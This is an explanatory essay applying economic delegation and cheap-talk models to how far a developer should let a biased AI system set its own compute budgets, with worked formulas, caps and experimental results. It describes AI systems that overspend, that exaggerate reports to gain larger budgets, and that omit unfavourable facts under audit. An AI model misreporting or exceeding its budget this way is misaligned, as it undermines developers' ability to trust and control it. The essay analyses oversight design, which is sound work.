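# How much autonomy to grant an AI system whose preferences differ from its developer's

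## What it means to hand a decision to an AI system with other preferences

In economics, delegation means handing a decision to someone who knows more about the case. The person who hands it over keeps the right to decide and can set limits. But the better-informed party often wants something slightly different. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, in cases such as regulators, juries and financial advisers. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have applied the economists' models to AI systems that act on a developer's behalf.

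Suppose a developer uses its AI system to run computing jobs, and the system decides how much compute (rented processor time) to buy for each one, from $0 to $1,000. Some jobs merit $50 and others $900. The system can tell how much a job merits by inspecting it, but the developer would have to do most of the work itself to find out. However, the system prefers to spend more than the developer does. It would spend $500 on a job that the developer thinks merits $400, perhaps because its training rewarded finished jobs regardless of the bill.

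The developer could let the system spend as much as it likes and accept that it will overspend on every job. It could instead fix the budget at $500 for every job, but this makes no use of what the system knows about each one. The $50 job would get ten times what it needs, and the $900 job would run out of money about halfway through. Or the developer could let the system choose any amount up to a limit. Lowering the limit reduces how much the system can overspend but leaves more of the large jobs short of money.

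Economists call the developer in this case the principal, the party that holds the right to decide and may hand it over. The AI system is the agent, the party that knows the case. The budget decision is also bounded, meaning that the possible actions, and so the possible harm, lie within a known range. The developer knows before any job starts that it cannot lose more than $1,000 in compute, or more than the value of a job left undone. It has no such assurance when the decision is which code to run on a live server.

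### The standard model

Let 1 stand for $1,000. The state, written θ, is the fact that determines the developer's best action. In the example it is the amount the job merits, a number between 0 and 1 that the agent sees and the developer does not. The action, written a, is the amount the agent actually spends. The payoffs are:

- developer: −(a − θ)²
- agent: −(a − θ − b)²

The developer does best, with a payoff of 0, when a equals θ. The agent does best when a equals θ + b, where the bias b is the distance between the agent's preferred action and the developer's in the same state. On the $400 job with a bias of $100, θ is 0.4 and b is 0.1. If the agent chooses, it spends 0.5 ($500) and the developer's payoff is −0.01, while if the developer chooses, the agent's payoff is −0.01. Saying that the agent "prefers" something here means only that its choices follow a consistent pattern.

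The conflict between developer and agent is fairly mild. They agree that bigger jobs deserve more money, and both would strongly object to spending $900 on a $100 job. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) points out that when the bias is the same in every state, the two sides agree on how strongly the action should respond to the state. Here they disagree only about the overall level of spending.

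The developer does not know θ, but it has a prior, the probabilities it assigns to the states before it sees any evidence. The standard model makes this prior uniform on 0 to 1, so one job in ten merits between $300 and $400, and one in ten merits between $800 and $900. The developer first announces a delegation set, the actions from which the agent may choose freely. The agent then inspects the job, learns θ, and takes the permitted action it likes best, and the developer must accept the agent's choice.

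A delegation set can contain any combination of actions. If it contains only $500, the developer has in effect kept the decision. It could also contain only $100, $500 and $900. Under full discretion, the set contains every action the agent could want. With a bias of $100, that means every amount up to $1,100, so an account limited to $1,000 restrains the agent a little. Most of the literature concerns sets with a cap, the highest action the agent may take, and no gaps below it.

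Faced with a cap, the agent spends θ + b when that is allowed and the cap itself when it is not. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, illustrate this with a bias of 0.25 and a cap of 0.7. In dollars, the agent wants $250 too much on every job and may never spend more than $700:

| The job merits | The agent would like | The agent spends | Error, from the developer's side |
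|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $450 | $450 | $250 too much |
| $450 | $700 | $700 | $250 too much |
| $600 | $850 | $700 | $100 too much |
| $700 | $950 | $700 | none |
| $900 | $1,150 | $700 | $200 too little |

With full discretion, the agent would overspend by $250 on every job. The $700 cap doesn't change what it spends on jobs that merit less than $450, but it reduces the overspend on jobs that merit between $450 and $700. Jobs that merit more than $700 get too little money, though the error is larger than under full discretion only on those that merit more than $950. Raising the cap to $800 would halve the shortfall on the $900 job, but it would also double the overspend on the $600 job and lead the agent to spend $100 too much on the $700 job, which the lower cap got exactly right. The best cap depends on b and on the prior.

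Bergemann and his co-authors call this set-up "certainly oversimplified". They keep it for two reasons. It measures how wrong an action is, and squared losses make the agent's best response a straight line and give a short formula for the best cap.

### Why the developer permits and does not pay

The usual remedy for conflicting interests is a payment that depends on the outcome. An owner who fears that a manager will overspend, for example, gives the manager a share of the profits. The theory of delegation starts from cases where such payments are impossible. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, give the example of a public regulator who can do little more than accept or reject a private firm's proposals. Anesi and Seidmann use the example of a judge who cannot pay jurors according to their verdict but can instruct them on which verdicts they may return. Alonso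 and Matouschek (2008) note in *Optimal delegation* that, without such payments, the contracting problem reduces to choosing a set of decisions from which the agent picks its favourite.

It is not obvious that an AI system belongs in this class. A deployed system draws no salary, but developers train such systems with rewards, which need not cost any money. In the model, deducting a charge of 2b from the agent's payoff for each unit it spends would lower its best choice from θ + b to θ in every state, making caps unnecessary.

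Part of the answer is that a developer can reward only what it can observe, and Bergemann and colleagues stress that this applies to the state as well as the action. If the developer could observe both exactly, it could set a reward for every combination and get precisely what it wants. But the invoice for a computing job shows only the action a, the amount spent, and not the state θ. Any reward based on the invoice therefore treats $600 well spent the same as $600 wasted.

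A flat charge per dollar avoids that objection because the developer can set it without knowing θ. But the developer must know b, and the agent must weigh the charge against its other aims at a known rate. Training guarantees neither, because it reinforces proxies for the behaviour the developer wants and produces opaque preferences. A cap requires much less. If it is enforced, the agent cannot exceed it, however much it wants to spend and however little it cares about penalties.

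Permission can also be described as a form of payment. Bergemann and his co-authors represent a forbidden action as one with a reward of minus infinity, so a cap is a very blunt reward schedule that gives zero up to the limit and minus infinity beyond it. They associate finely graded schedules with training and blunt ones with deployment, where, for instance, a user decides how much of a computer an AI system may control.

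### Bias and plain error

An AI system can miss the developer's preferred action without having different preferences. Suppose the developer would spend $400 on a certain kind of job. A steady system always spends $500, while an erratic one spends $300 half the time and $500 the other half. Each is off by $100 on every job, so their squared errors are equal. Over a thousand jobs, though, the steady system overspends by $100,000 and the erratic one comes out roughly even. The developer could also average several estimates from the erratic system to get close to $400, but the steady system's average would still be $500.

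Statisticians split squared error in the same way, into squared bias (bias is the average error) and variance (the scatter around that average). Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied this split to language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They held each model fixed, generally asked it each question at least 30 times, and computed the share of the error that came from variance. The steady system above would score 0 on this measure and the erratic one 1. For models released in 2025, the share rose on science questions, coding tasks and safety evaluations as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and, in a noisy trend, less consistent errors on the hardest. If long computing jobs behave the same way, much of the deviation a developer sees in its bills will be variance, and a cap chosen to offset bias will address only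 the rest.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, doubt that variation in a model's answers shows incoherence. A coherent agent will give different answers when a question is ambiguous or when it does not care which answer it gives. Both happen easily with budgets. "Spend what the job needs" can mean the bare minimum or a comfortable margin, and a system may not care whether it spends $390 or $410. To screen out such cases, they wrote 175 short questions that each had a single reading and either high stakes or a clear-cut answer. They put each question to a model 20 times and had another model sort the replies into incompatible positions. Commercial chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question. Models that researchers had finetuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour mostly did much worse.

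They built the test to catch only glaring contradictions, so they do not claim that the result proves the commercial models coherent. They do dispute the finding about size, reporting that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend in Hägele's own data. I would not use either trend to predict how a system spends money, since neither group tested anything like a budget. But the exchange does give a developer a reason to make the instruction more precise before attributing scattered spending to incompetence.

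Consistent overspending does not prove that preferences differ either. A system that always overestimates how much memory jobs need will also spend $500 on the $400 job. The standard model rules this out because it assumes the agent sees θ exactly, so any gap must come from b. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) separates inaccurate beliefs from differing values. It describes an agent by how closely its values match those of the person delegating, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the acts and problems open to it. In its account, people hire financial advisers whose fees they resent because the advisers' competence outweighs the mismatch in values.

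When choosing a spending cap, it hardly matters whether a system overspends by mistake or by preference. A system that overestimates every job by $100 and one that prefers to spend $100 extra will produce identical bills under any limit. The difference matters a great deal when fixing the problem, because better data on past jobs would correct the mistake but leave the preference unchanged.

### Where the theory comes from

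The economist Bengt Holmström began this line of work at Stanford with a 1977 working paper, *On Decentralization, Incentives and Control*, and a 1978 doctoral thesis. His published account, *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984), sets up the choice of a delegation set and examines when a single interval is best. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) covers the related problem of advice, where the informed party only sends a message and the listener is free to ignore it. In their model, the informed party reports only a range in which the state lies, and under some further assumptions the reports are more informative when the parties' preferences are more similar. The two works cite each other and share a benchmark example with a uniform state, squared losses and constant bias. Anesi and Seidmann note that delegation differs from the advice game only in that the listener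 commits beforehand to how it will respond to each message.

Older models of delegation assume that the principal knows the agent's bias, which Herrmann and colleagues call unrealistic for AI systems. The papers on AI change this assumption. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), the designer cannot tell whether the AI wants to help or do harm, and limits the possible damage by controlling the AI's information and discretion. Bergemann and his co-authors consider a milder conflict, such as an AI that prefers extra compute. Their model has a numerical bias that the designer may not know and a cap that can represent a limit on spending, tool use or authorisation.

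Three assumptions of the economic models do not fit well with systems that acquire their behaviour through training. The first is common priors, which means that developer and agent start from the same probabilities and know it, whereas the general framework of Bergemann and colleagues requires only that they agree on what can happen. The second is quadratic loss, which means that the loss from an error in either direction is the square of its size, so $200 too much is four times as bad as $100 too much and as bad as $200 too little. The third is stationary preferences, which means that the bias is the same in every period and setting, as it is in Alonso and Matouschek's *Relational Delegation* (2004), where a long-lived principal deals with a series of short-lived agents.

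## Choosing between keeping the decision, asking for advice and handing it over

Suppose the system's bias is $200, so b is 0.2, and the developer knows this. The developer can keep the decision and set each budget without consulting the system. It can ask the system how much each job merits and then set the budget itself. Or it can hand the decision over and let the system choose how much to spend.

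A developer that keeps the decision and doesn't ask for advice does best by spending $500 on every job, the middle of the range. Its expected loss is the variance of the uniform prior, 1/12 or about 0.083. Under full discretion the system spends $200 too much on every job, so the loss is always 0.2², or 0.040. The account must then allow up to $1,200, because the system spends that much on a $1,000 job. Taking square roots converts these losses to dollars: the fixed budget is off by $289 on a typical job, and the system's choice by $200. Handing over the decision is therefore better than keeping it.

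Asking for advice would be better still if the system reported θ honestly, because the developer could then spend exactly what the job merits and lose nothing. But only the system knows θ, and it would like the developer to spend $200 more than the job merits.

### How advice loses its detail

If the developer believes every report, the system can get the $600 it wants for a $400 job by reporting $600. The developer could respond by subtracting $200 from every report, but the system would then report $800, and the developer would have to subtract $400. The system can offset any subtraction by raising its report by the same amount. Exact reporting is therefore not an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

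Crawford and Sobel showed that vaguer reports can still be credible. Suppose the system may only call a job "small" or "large", and the developer sets a fixed budget for each. The system can no longer exaggerate slightly, so it must choose between a budget below what it wants and one that may be far above it. On the smallest jobs, it prefers the lower budget.

Wolitzky's MIT course notes, *Lecture 4* (2024), derive where the line between "small" and "large" must fall. A developer that knows only that θ lies in a certain range spends the midpoint, which is the average under a uniform prior. The system must be indifferent between the two budgets for a job exactly at the boundary between two ranges. If it preferred the higher budget, it would also prefer it for slightly smaller jobs and would start calling those large.

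Let the boundary be t, the length of the range below it ℓ, and the length of the range above it m. The two budgets are t − ℓ/2 and t + m/2, and the system wants t + b. It is indifferent when both budgets are equally far from t + b:

b + ℓ/2 = m/2 − b, which gives m = ℓ + 4b.

Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the first has length ℓ₁, their lengths add up to Nℓ₁ + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. The first range has a positive length only if 2N(N−1)b is below 1, which limits how many different messages the system can credibly send.

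With b at 0.2, the formula gives 0.8 for two messages and 2.4 for three. The value must be below 1, so the system can use at most two different messages. The first range has length 0.1, so "small" covers jobs that need up to $100 and "large" covers the rest. The developer spends $50 on small jobs and $550 on large ones. On a $100 job the system wants $300, which is $250 from either budget, so it is indifferent between them, as the condition requires. The developer's expected loss is 0.061, a typical error of $247. Advice improves on the fixed budget only by identifying the smallest jobs. The developer can believe the system when it reports a small job because the system is known to want more money.

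This is the best the two sides can do with advice, but they may do worse. If the developer ignores every message, the system has no reason to make its messages informative, and if they are uninformative, the developer is right to ignore them. Economists call this babbling, and it is an equilibrium at any bias, but they usually assume that the parties settle on the most informative equilibrium. One reason, given by Wolitzky, is that with squared losses the system's expected loss is the developer's plus b², so both sides prefer more informative advice. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies and repairs mistakes in the original proof, but the general result has held up.

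The argument depends on jobs coming in every size. Suppose instead that every job merits $50, $500 or $950. On a $50 job, the system prefers $250. An honest report gets it $200 less than that, and claiming the next size up gets it $250 more, so it reports honestly. The same holds for a $500 job. A developer whose jobs fall into a few sizes can therefore ask the system and rely on its answer, provided neighbouring sizes differ by at least twice the bias.

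### Why handing over usually beats asking

Here are the expected losses at several levels of bias, with jobs of every size again:

| Bias | Messages possible | Keeping the decision | Advice | Full discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 7 | 0.0833 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| $50 | 3 | 0.0833 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| $100 | 2 | 0.0833 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| $200 | 2 | 0.0833 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| $270 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0729 |
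| $300 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

Full discretion beats advice in every row where the system can send more than one message. A short calculation shows that this is no accident. A job falls in a range of length ℓ with probability ℓ, and the average squared error within that range is ℓ²/12. Adding up ℓ³/12 over N ranges, each longer than the last by 4b, gives a total loss of

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

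The loss under full discretion is b². With two messages, the second term alone equals b², and it grows with the number of messages. In this model, then, any informative advice leads to a larger loss than full discretion.

The ratio between the two losses is largest when the bias is small. With a bias of $10, the system can send seven messages, but the ranges grow so quickly that the highest covers every job from $737 to $1,000. Advice then loses 33 times as much as full discretion. Both losses are tiny, though, so a developer that asks this almost perfectly aligned system for advice loses only 0.003 more than if it gave the system full discretion. At a bias of $100 or $200, the difference is about 0.021.

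Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that delegation is better than asking for advice unless the conflict is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the running example, advice stops working altogether at a bias of $250. Full discretion is better than a fixed budget only up to a bias of about $289, and a cap can improve on full discretion even below that level.

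### The promise not to overrule

Advice and full discretion can involve the same messages. If the system recommends a budget for each job and the developer has promised to approve it, the system can recommend $600 for a $400 job and get it, just as if it controlled the account.

Without the promise, the developer sees a request for $600, works out that the job merits $400, and cuts the budget. A system that expects the cut will ask for more, and the developer can then learn less from its requests. The developer would gain by breaking the promise on any single job, but it has the information to do so only because the system expects it to keep the promise. Wolitzky notes that this commitment allows delegation to achieve more outcomes than advice can.

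Dessein found that keeping a right of veto typically makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This counts against some reassuring compromises that include a veto, such as a rule that a person must approve every purchase.

But this reasoning assumes that the system adjusts its requests to how the developer treats them. A system with fixed weights and no information about past approvals has little basis for doing so. Training the system on the budgets it received gives it that basis, whether or not the developer intends this. Keeping the promise over many jobs is also harder than making it once.

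### Where asking does as well or better

Dessein's ranking depends on the decision being a matter of degree. *Accept or Reject* examines a principal that can only approve or refuse a project. If the principal has no information of its own, informative advice leads to the same outcome as delegation. For example, a developer might have to either run a job at a fixed price or drop it. The system recommends every job it would run itself, including some the developer would drop. The developer can't tell which ones those are, so it follows the recommendations as long as the recommended jobs are worth running on average. Promising to follow them wouldn't change the outcome, because the developer can't approve a job and then scale it back.

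The ranking also depends on the bias being constant. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, point out that either advice or full discretion can be better when the conflict depends on what the agent knows, a case that Dessein had already discussed. For example, a system might agree with the developer about most jobs and want to overspend only on those that use a particular tool. Its advice can then be accurate for most jobs, while full discretion would let it overspend on the rest.

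An agent may also dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models an informed party whose payoff falls when it misreports. This can make its messages more informative, and asking for advice more attractive relative to delegation. If training makes an AI system averse to false statements but doesn't change its preference for spending, the developer may do better to ask the system for the facts than to let it act on them.

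A biased adviser may also answer some questions honestly. Wolitzky presents an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good it sells, so it can credibly say which is better. This advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves both sides better off. Similarly, an AI system that wants more compute overall may be just as credible about how to divide a fixed $1,000 between two jobs, if it doesn't favour either job.

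The developer could also consult two systems with different biases. If their reports match, it spends the reported amount. If they differ, it concludes that the job is extreme and chooses a budget that both systems dislike. Neither system then gains by misreporting alone, as long as the range of possible jobs is large compared with the biases. I find this less convincing in practice because the developer has to draw an odd conclusion from a disagreement. Two systems with similar training may also exaggerate in the same way, so their reports would match but both be wrong.

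### When somebody has to do the investigating

So far we have assumed that the agent knows θ without having to work to learn it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) studied the case where both the principal and the agent must work to find out which project is best. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A principal that has formal authority but has learned nothing will approve the agent's proposal for fear of picking something worse, which gives the agent real authority.

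In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal and the agent each choose how hard to investigate, and each then learns either everything about the projects or nothing. If the principal has formal authority and is informed, it picks its own favourite and the agent's work is wasted, which weakens the agent's reason to investigate. Suppose the principal becomes informed half the time, and the agent gets 60% of its maximum benefit when the principal's favourite goes ahead. Under the principal's authority, becoming informed is worth 50% of that maximum to the agent, since it matters only when the principal is ignorant. If the agent has formal authority, it gets the full benefit when informed and 30% on average when not, so becoming informed is worth 70%. Delegation therefore gives the agent more reason to investigate, but the principal loses control over the decision. That loss is hardest to justify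 when the principal is already well informed, and Aghion and Tirole expect organisations to keep decisions about their core business for this reason.

They also describe contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can reverse the action afterwards. The principal loses something by reversing an action, so it does this only when the damage is substantial. A developer could do the same by letting the system start any job and stopping only those whose bills look badly wrong. In their model, this arrangement falls between full delegation and none, both in how much initiative it encourages and in how much control the principal gives up.

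It isn't clear that an AI system investigates less when a person can overrule it, because training may have fixed how thoroughly it inspects a job before anyone decides who approves the budget. Aghion and Tirole's point about the principal applies more easily to AI systems. In their account, an overloaded principal has no time to learn about each project and endorses many that it would have rejected if it had known more. A developer's employee who must approve 500 budgets a day is in that position. The employee has the formal authority but the system makes the decisions, so the developer has handed them over without choosing to and without setting a limit.

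Giving an AI authority can also reduce human effort. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) consider a principal who must choose whether a person or an AI decides. The AI's choices may be closer to what the principal wants, but the person has less reason to investigate if the AI will decide anyway. When the person's effort is valuable enough, the principal may give the person authority and invest less in making the AI reliable. This seems a minor worry for the compute budget, since the developer wants to avoid the inspection. It matters more if the developer also relies on its engineers to notice jobs that nobody should run.

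### When the developer knows something too

A developer with records of past jobs knows more than the standard model assumes. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, studies a principal that sees a prediction and then either acts on it or delegates to an agent with further private information. Xu has in mind an algorithm that makes the prediction and a human who may take the decision, but the logic works equally well when a human makes the prediction and an algorithm may take the decision.

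Suppose the only choice is between a $900 run and a $100 run, and the records suggest a 40% chance that the job is large. The developer wants the $900 run only if that chance is above 50%, while the system wants it whenever the chance is above 30%. If the system's inspection will change the estimate to either 10% or 80%, they will agree either way, so the developer should delegate. If the inspection can change the estimate only to 35% or 60%, the system will choose the $900 run whatever it finds, so the developer does better by choosing the $100 run itself.

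Xu proves that delegation strictly helps only when the agent's information could lead to either action and the principal would agree each time if it saw the same information. So the agent's findings must shift the probability by more than the width of the range in which the two disagree, which is 20 percentage points in this example.

Better information can even make it worse to delegate to a biased agent. Suppose the chance is 20% based on the records. If a crude inspection moves it to either 10% or 25%, it stays below the system's 30% threshold, so the system always picks the cheap run, as the developer would. If a sharper inspection moves it to either 5% or 40%, the system picks the expensive run at 40%, when the developer would still pick the cheap one. A developer that improves its system's ability to assess jobs should therefore reconsider who decides.

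Xu warns about rules that require a human in the loop. If the human's preferences differ from the principal's, always giving the human the final decision makes some decisions worse than a fully automatic system would. Xu's motivating case is child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment. Reports with very high scores go forward automatically, and a social worker decides the others. Xu considers a social worker who knows more about the family but investigates too rarely because investigating is burdensome. The principal should then let the score decide whenever the worker's knowledge is unlikely to outweigh that reluctance.

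The developer might also gather information itself. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment (2025)* models a person who can act on prior beliefs, acquire an imperfect signal, or delegate to a generative AI. If the signal is too noisy to be worthwhile, the person either acts on the prior or delegates. People with unusual preferences are less likely to delegate. In that model, the AI can choose wrongly on any particular problem, but its errors average out across problems. The running example is less favourable to delegation because a steady $200 overspend doesn't average out.

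All these comparisons concern a single kind of decision. Herrmann and colleagues find that a principal should be willing to delegate every decision only if it has what they call total trust in the agent. This means that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, the principal must come to expect the same. They assume that the agent shares the principal's payoffs, so the condition concerns only the agent's beliefs. Few systems will meet this condition. A system worth trusting with compute budgets may still be a poor judge of which customers will pay, so the developer has to make the comparison again for each kind of decision.

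### What people do in the laboratory

People keep control more often than they should according to the theory. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) tested a version of Aghion and Tirole's model in which subordinates had to make an effort to become informed. The participants in charge often kept authority when giving it up would have earned them more. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof describe a similar pattern in an experiment by Lai and Lim (2012), in which workers were fully informed from the start. Many managers refused to delegate even though delegation paid better, perhaps because they expected workers to tell them something useful anyway.

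Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof also let managers limit what the worker could choose. Their 466 participants played as managers or workers in Amsterdam, in sessions that began in 2014. A manager had to choose one of three projects, and only the worker knew which of four situations applied. In three of them, both preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager earned 120 points from project A and 10 from project C, while the worker earned 10 from A and 120 from C. Project B gave each 80. The experimenters set the chance that their preferences matched at 75%, 60% or 40%. After practising with both arrangements, managers chose either to hear the worker's message and decide themselves or to delegate with whatever restrictions they liked.

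Managers kept the decision in 63% of cases when agreement was most likely and in 71% when it was least likely, but the trend was not statistically significant. The chance of agreement had a clearer effect on the limits they set. When the experimenters made them delegate, managers allowed an average of 2.6 projects at a 75% chance of agreement and 1.7 at 40%. Managers also seem to have been more willing to delegate when they could set limits. In later rounds, where they could not, they kept the decision in 85% of cases at a 60% chance of agreement and in 94% at 40%.

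The workers mostly told the truth when interests agreed. When interests conflicted, they admitted the conflict or declined to give information in only 2% to 12% of cases. At the lowest level of agreement, theory predicted that their messages would carry no information, but they carried a lot. Even so, managers at that level who used the workers' knowledge, through advice or delegation, earned less on average than they would have by always choosing project A. At a 60% chance of agreement, managers earned significantly more from advice than from delegation, and at the other two levels the difference was not significant.

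The experiment only weakly supports copying the managers' caution, because the game had a conflict that only the worker could see, and Dessein's ranking can fail in such cases. Keeping control would be harder to defend if the bias were a constant $200. The experiment is better evidence that people facing a conflict of interest readily adjust the limits they set, even when they are reluctant to delegate.

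### What language models do when asked for advice

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models in the adviser's place in Crawford and Sobel's game. They told each model the state, its bias and the payoffs, and asked for one short message. The biases ranged from zero to 0.12, or $120 in the running example. The full study involved 39,569 model calls.

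The models generally reported the state plus their bias rather than a range, so a model with a bias of $120 would report $520 for a $400 job. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (complete information), their messages averaged about 0.82 at the largest bias, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. This average excludes Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format too often. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

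The newer models could produce the vague messages if prompted. When told how many ranges the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models gave a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the four older ones almost never did. The formula is standard, so the models may have remembered it from their training data. Following the hint raised the adviser's own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias, because the simulated developer had already learned how to interpret that adviser's messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore make no claim about how the models would behave when vagueness benefits the adviser.

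If a deployed system behaved this way, it would reverse the ranking of advice and discretion. The developer could subtract the $120 bias from each report and spend exactly what the job merits, while full discretion would lose 0.0144 on every job. But this would work only if the developer knew the bias, which the experimenters had written into the prompt, and if the system kept adding the same amount after the subtractions began.

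Training could undo that. *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2024), cited by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, reports simulations in which programs learned to play the same game by reinforcement. Their messages tended to become less informative as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. A developer that rewards its system for finished jobs while cutting every request by $120 gives the system a reason to ask for more.

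Checking the reports helps, but the AI system may then distort them in a different way. *Verification Required (2026)* had language models try to persuade one another and reran one pairing under different rules about how far the receiver could rely on the messages. When the rules required disclosure, the sender largely stopped inventing facts and began to leave out unfavourable ones. When messages were less credible, the receiver became more suspicious and pessimistic. A developer that audits the figures in a budget request should therefore specify which figures the request must contain, including any that would support a smaller budget.

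## Setting the limit when the bias is known

A developer that lets an AI system decide its own budget still has to set the rules for doing so. The developer might subtract some amount from every request, approve small requests in full, or offer a few standard budgets. If the developer knows the system's bias, choosing among these rules is simpler than it looks, because each is equivalent to a list of permitted budgets.

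### Why every rule is a delegation set

Any rule that turns the system's report into a budget, without payments or chance, is equivalent to a list of budgets from which the system chooses. The system knows the rule, so for each job it sends whichever report leads to the budget it likes best. It would choose that same budget from a list of every budget the rule can produce. Conversely, any list can serve as a rule under which the system names an amount on the list and receives it. Ball and Gao (2024), in *Benefiting from Bias*, note that this equivalence covers every deterministic rule to which the principal (here, the developer) can commit.

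Suppose the bias is $200, reports cannot exceed $1,000, and the developer commits to paying $200 less than the system reports. As in the advice game, the system raises its reports to cancel the subtraction, but here it eventually reaches the $1,000 maximum. For a $700 job, the system wants $900, but even a $1,000 report brings only $800. The rule therefore has the same effect as an $800 cap.

The equivalence fails if payments are allowed, because the system would then weigh the money as well as the budget. It also fails if the developer can use chance to make large requests risky, for instance by refusing one in ten of them outright. Anesi and Seidmann cite two proofs that the principal gains nothing from such gambles in the standard model.

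Under any delegation set, as jobs get larger, spending can only rise in step with what the system wants, stay flat, or jump from one permitted amount to the next at a job where the system is indifferent between them. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) calls these patterns escalators and stairs. The developer would like spending to rise smoothly while staying $200 below what the system wants, but no set achieves this. If the set contains all the amounts the developer would like, the system takes the higher ones meant for larger jobs.

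### Where to put the cap

A cap c binds on every job that merits more autonomy than c − b. Raising the cap slightly adds the same small amount of autonomy to each of those jobs, which helps the ones that merit more than c and hurts the ones that merit between c − b and c.

Under the uniform prior, the jobs whose results get worse cover a stretch of length b, and the jobs whose results improve cover a stretch of length 1 − c. Within each stretch, the errors are spread evenly from zero to the length of the stretch. The gain and the harm therefore balance when the stretches are equally long, which gives c = 1 − b.

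The developer's expected loss confirms this. The system overspends by b on a share c − b of the jobs, and the squared errors on the rest add up to [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3, so

L(c) = (c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The slope of L is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. Substituting that cap gives a loss of b² − 4b³/3. The formula holds for b up to 1/2:

| Bias | Best cap | Share of jobs on which the system gets what it wants | Loss with the cap | Loss under full discretion |
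|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $900 | 80% | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| $200 | $800 | 60% | 0.0293 | 0.0400 |
| $300 | $700 | 40% | 0.0540 | 0.0900 |
| $500 | $500 | 0% | 0.0833 | 0.2500 |

With a bias of $200, the cap lowers the typical error from $200 to $171. The gain is modest because the system still overspends by the full $200 on every job that merits less than $600. The cap helps more with a bias of $300. Full discretion is then worse than a fixed budget, which has a loss of 0.0833, but capped discretion is much better than either. With a bias of $500, the system wants at least $500 for every job, so it always spends the cap, and the developer might as well set a fixed budget.

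A small mistake in the cap raises the loss only slightly. With a bias of $200, the loss is 0.0293 at the optimal cap, 0.0317 at a cap of $700, and 0.0310 at a cap of $900.

Other priors call for other caps. Ball and Gao give the general condition. If θ* is the smallest job on which the cap binds, the best cap satisfies

θ* + b = E[θ | θ ≥ θ*].

The cap should equal the average merit of the jobs on which it binds. The $800 cap binds on jobs that merit between $600 and $1,000, and these merit $800 on average. Suppose instead that small jobs are more common, with frequency falling linearly to zero at $1,000. With the same bias, a $600 cap would bind on jobs that merit more than $400. Those jobs merit $600 on average, so $600 is the best cap.

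This condition also lets the developer check a cap without a calculation based on the bias. The jobs on which the cap binds are easy to find, because the system spends exactly the cap on them. Engineers can inspect a sample of these jobs and estimate how much spending each one merited. If the average estimate is above the cap, the cap is too low. The inspections cost money, but the developer needs them only when it reviews the cap.

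### Why a gap usually hurts

Holmström proved that, in the standard model, no set of permitted amounts serves the developer better than a capped interval. Forbidding some amounts below the cap therefore doesn't help. Suppose the developer permits everything up to $800 except amounts between $400 and $600. When the system prefers $450 it now takes $400, and when it prefers $550 it takes $600. These changes cancel out across the affected jobs, so the average overspend is still $200, but the amounts vary more around that average, which leaves the developer worse off. A gap of width g affects a share g of the jobs and adds g²/12 to the average squared error on those jobs, so it raises the average across all jobs by g³/12. Here g is 0.2, so the increase is about 0.0007.

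The changes cancel only because all sizes are equally common. If jobs become rarer as they get larger, more of the affected jobs fall in the lower half of the gap, where the system has to spend less than it wants. For a small gap, the cost becomes

(g³/12)(f + b f′),

where f is the frequency of jobs at that size and f′ is its slope. The gap still hurts as long as f′/f is greater than −1/b. Ball and Gao assume this condition when the bias is constant, and they credit Martimort and Semenov (2006) with an earlier sufficient condition on the distribution in the same setting. With a bias of $200, the condition fails where the frequency of jobs halves within about $139. With a bias of $50, it would have to halve within about $35.

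### When closer preferences earn more discretion

In the table, the cap falls by a dollar for every dollar of bias. Ball and Gao prove more generally that a larger bias in every state lowers the best cap. Political scientists use the term "ally principle" for the idea that agents with closer preferences get more discretion. Ball and Gao's proof assumes that the agent already knows the state and that the conditions hold under which a capped interval is the best set.

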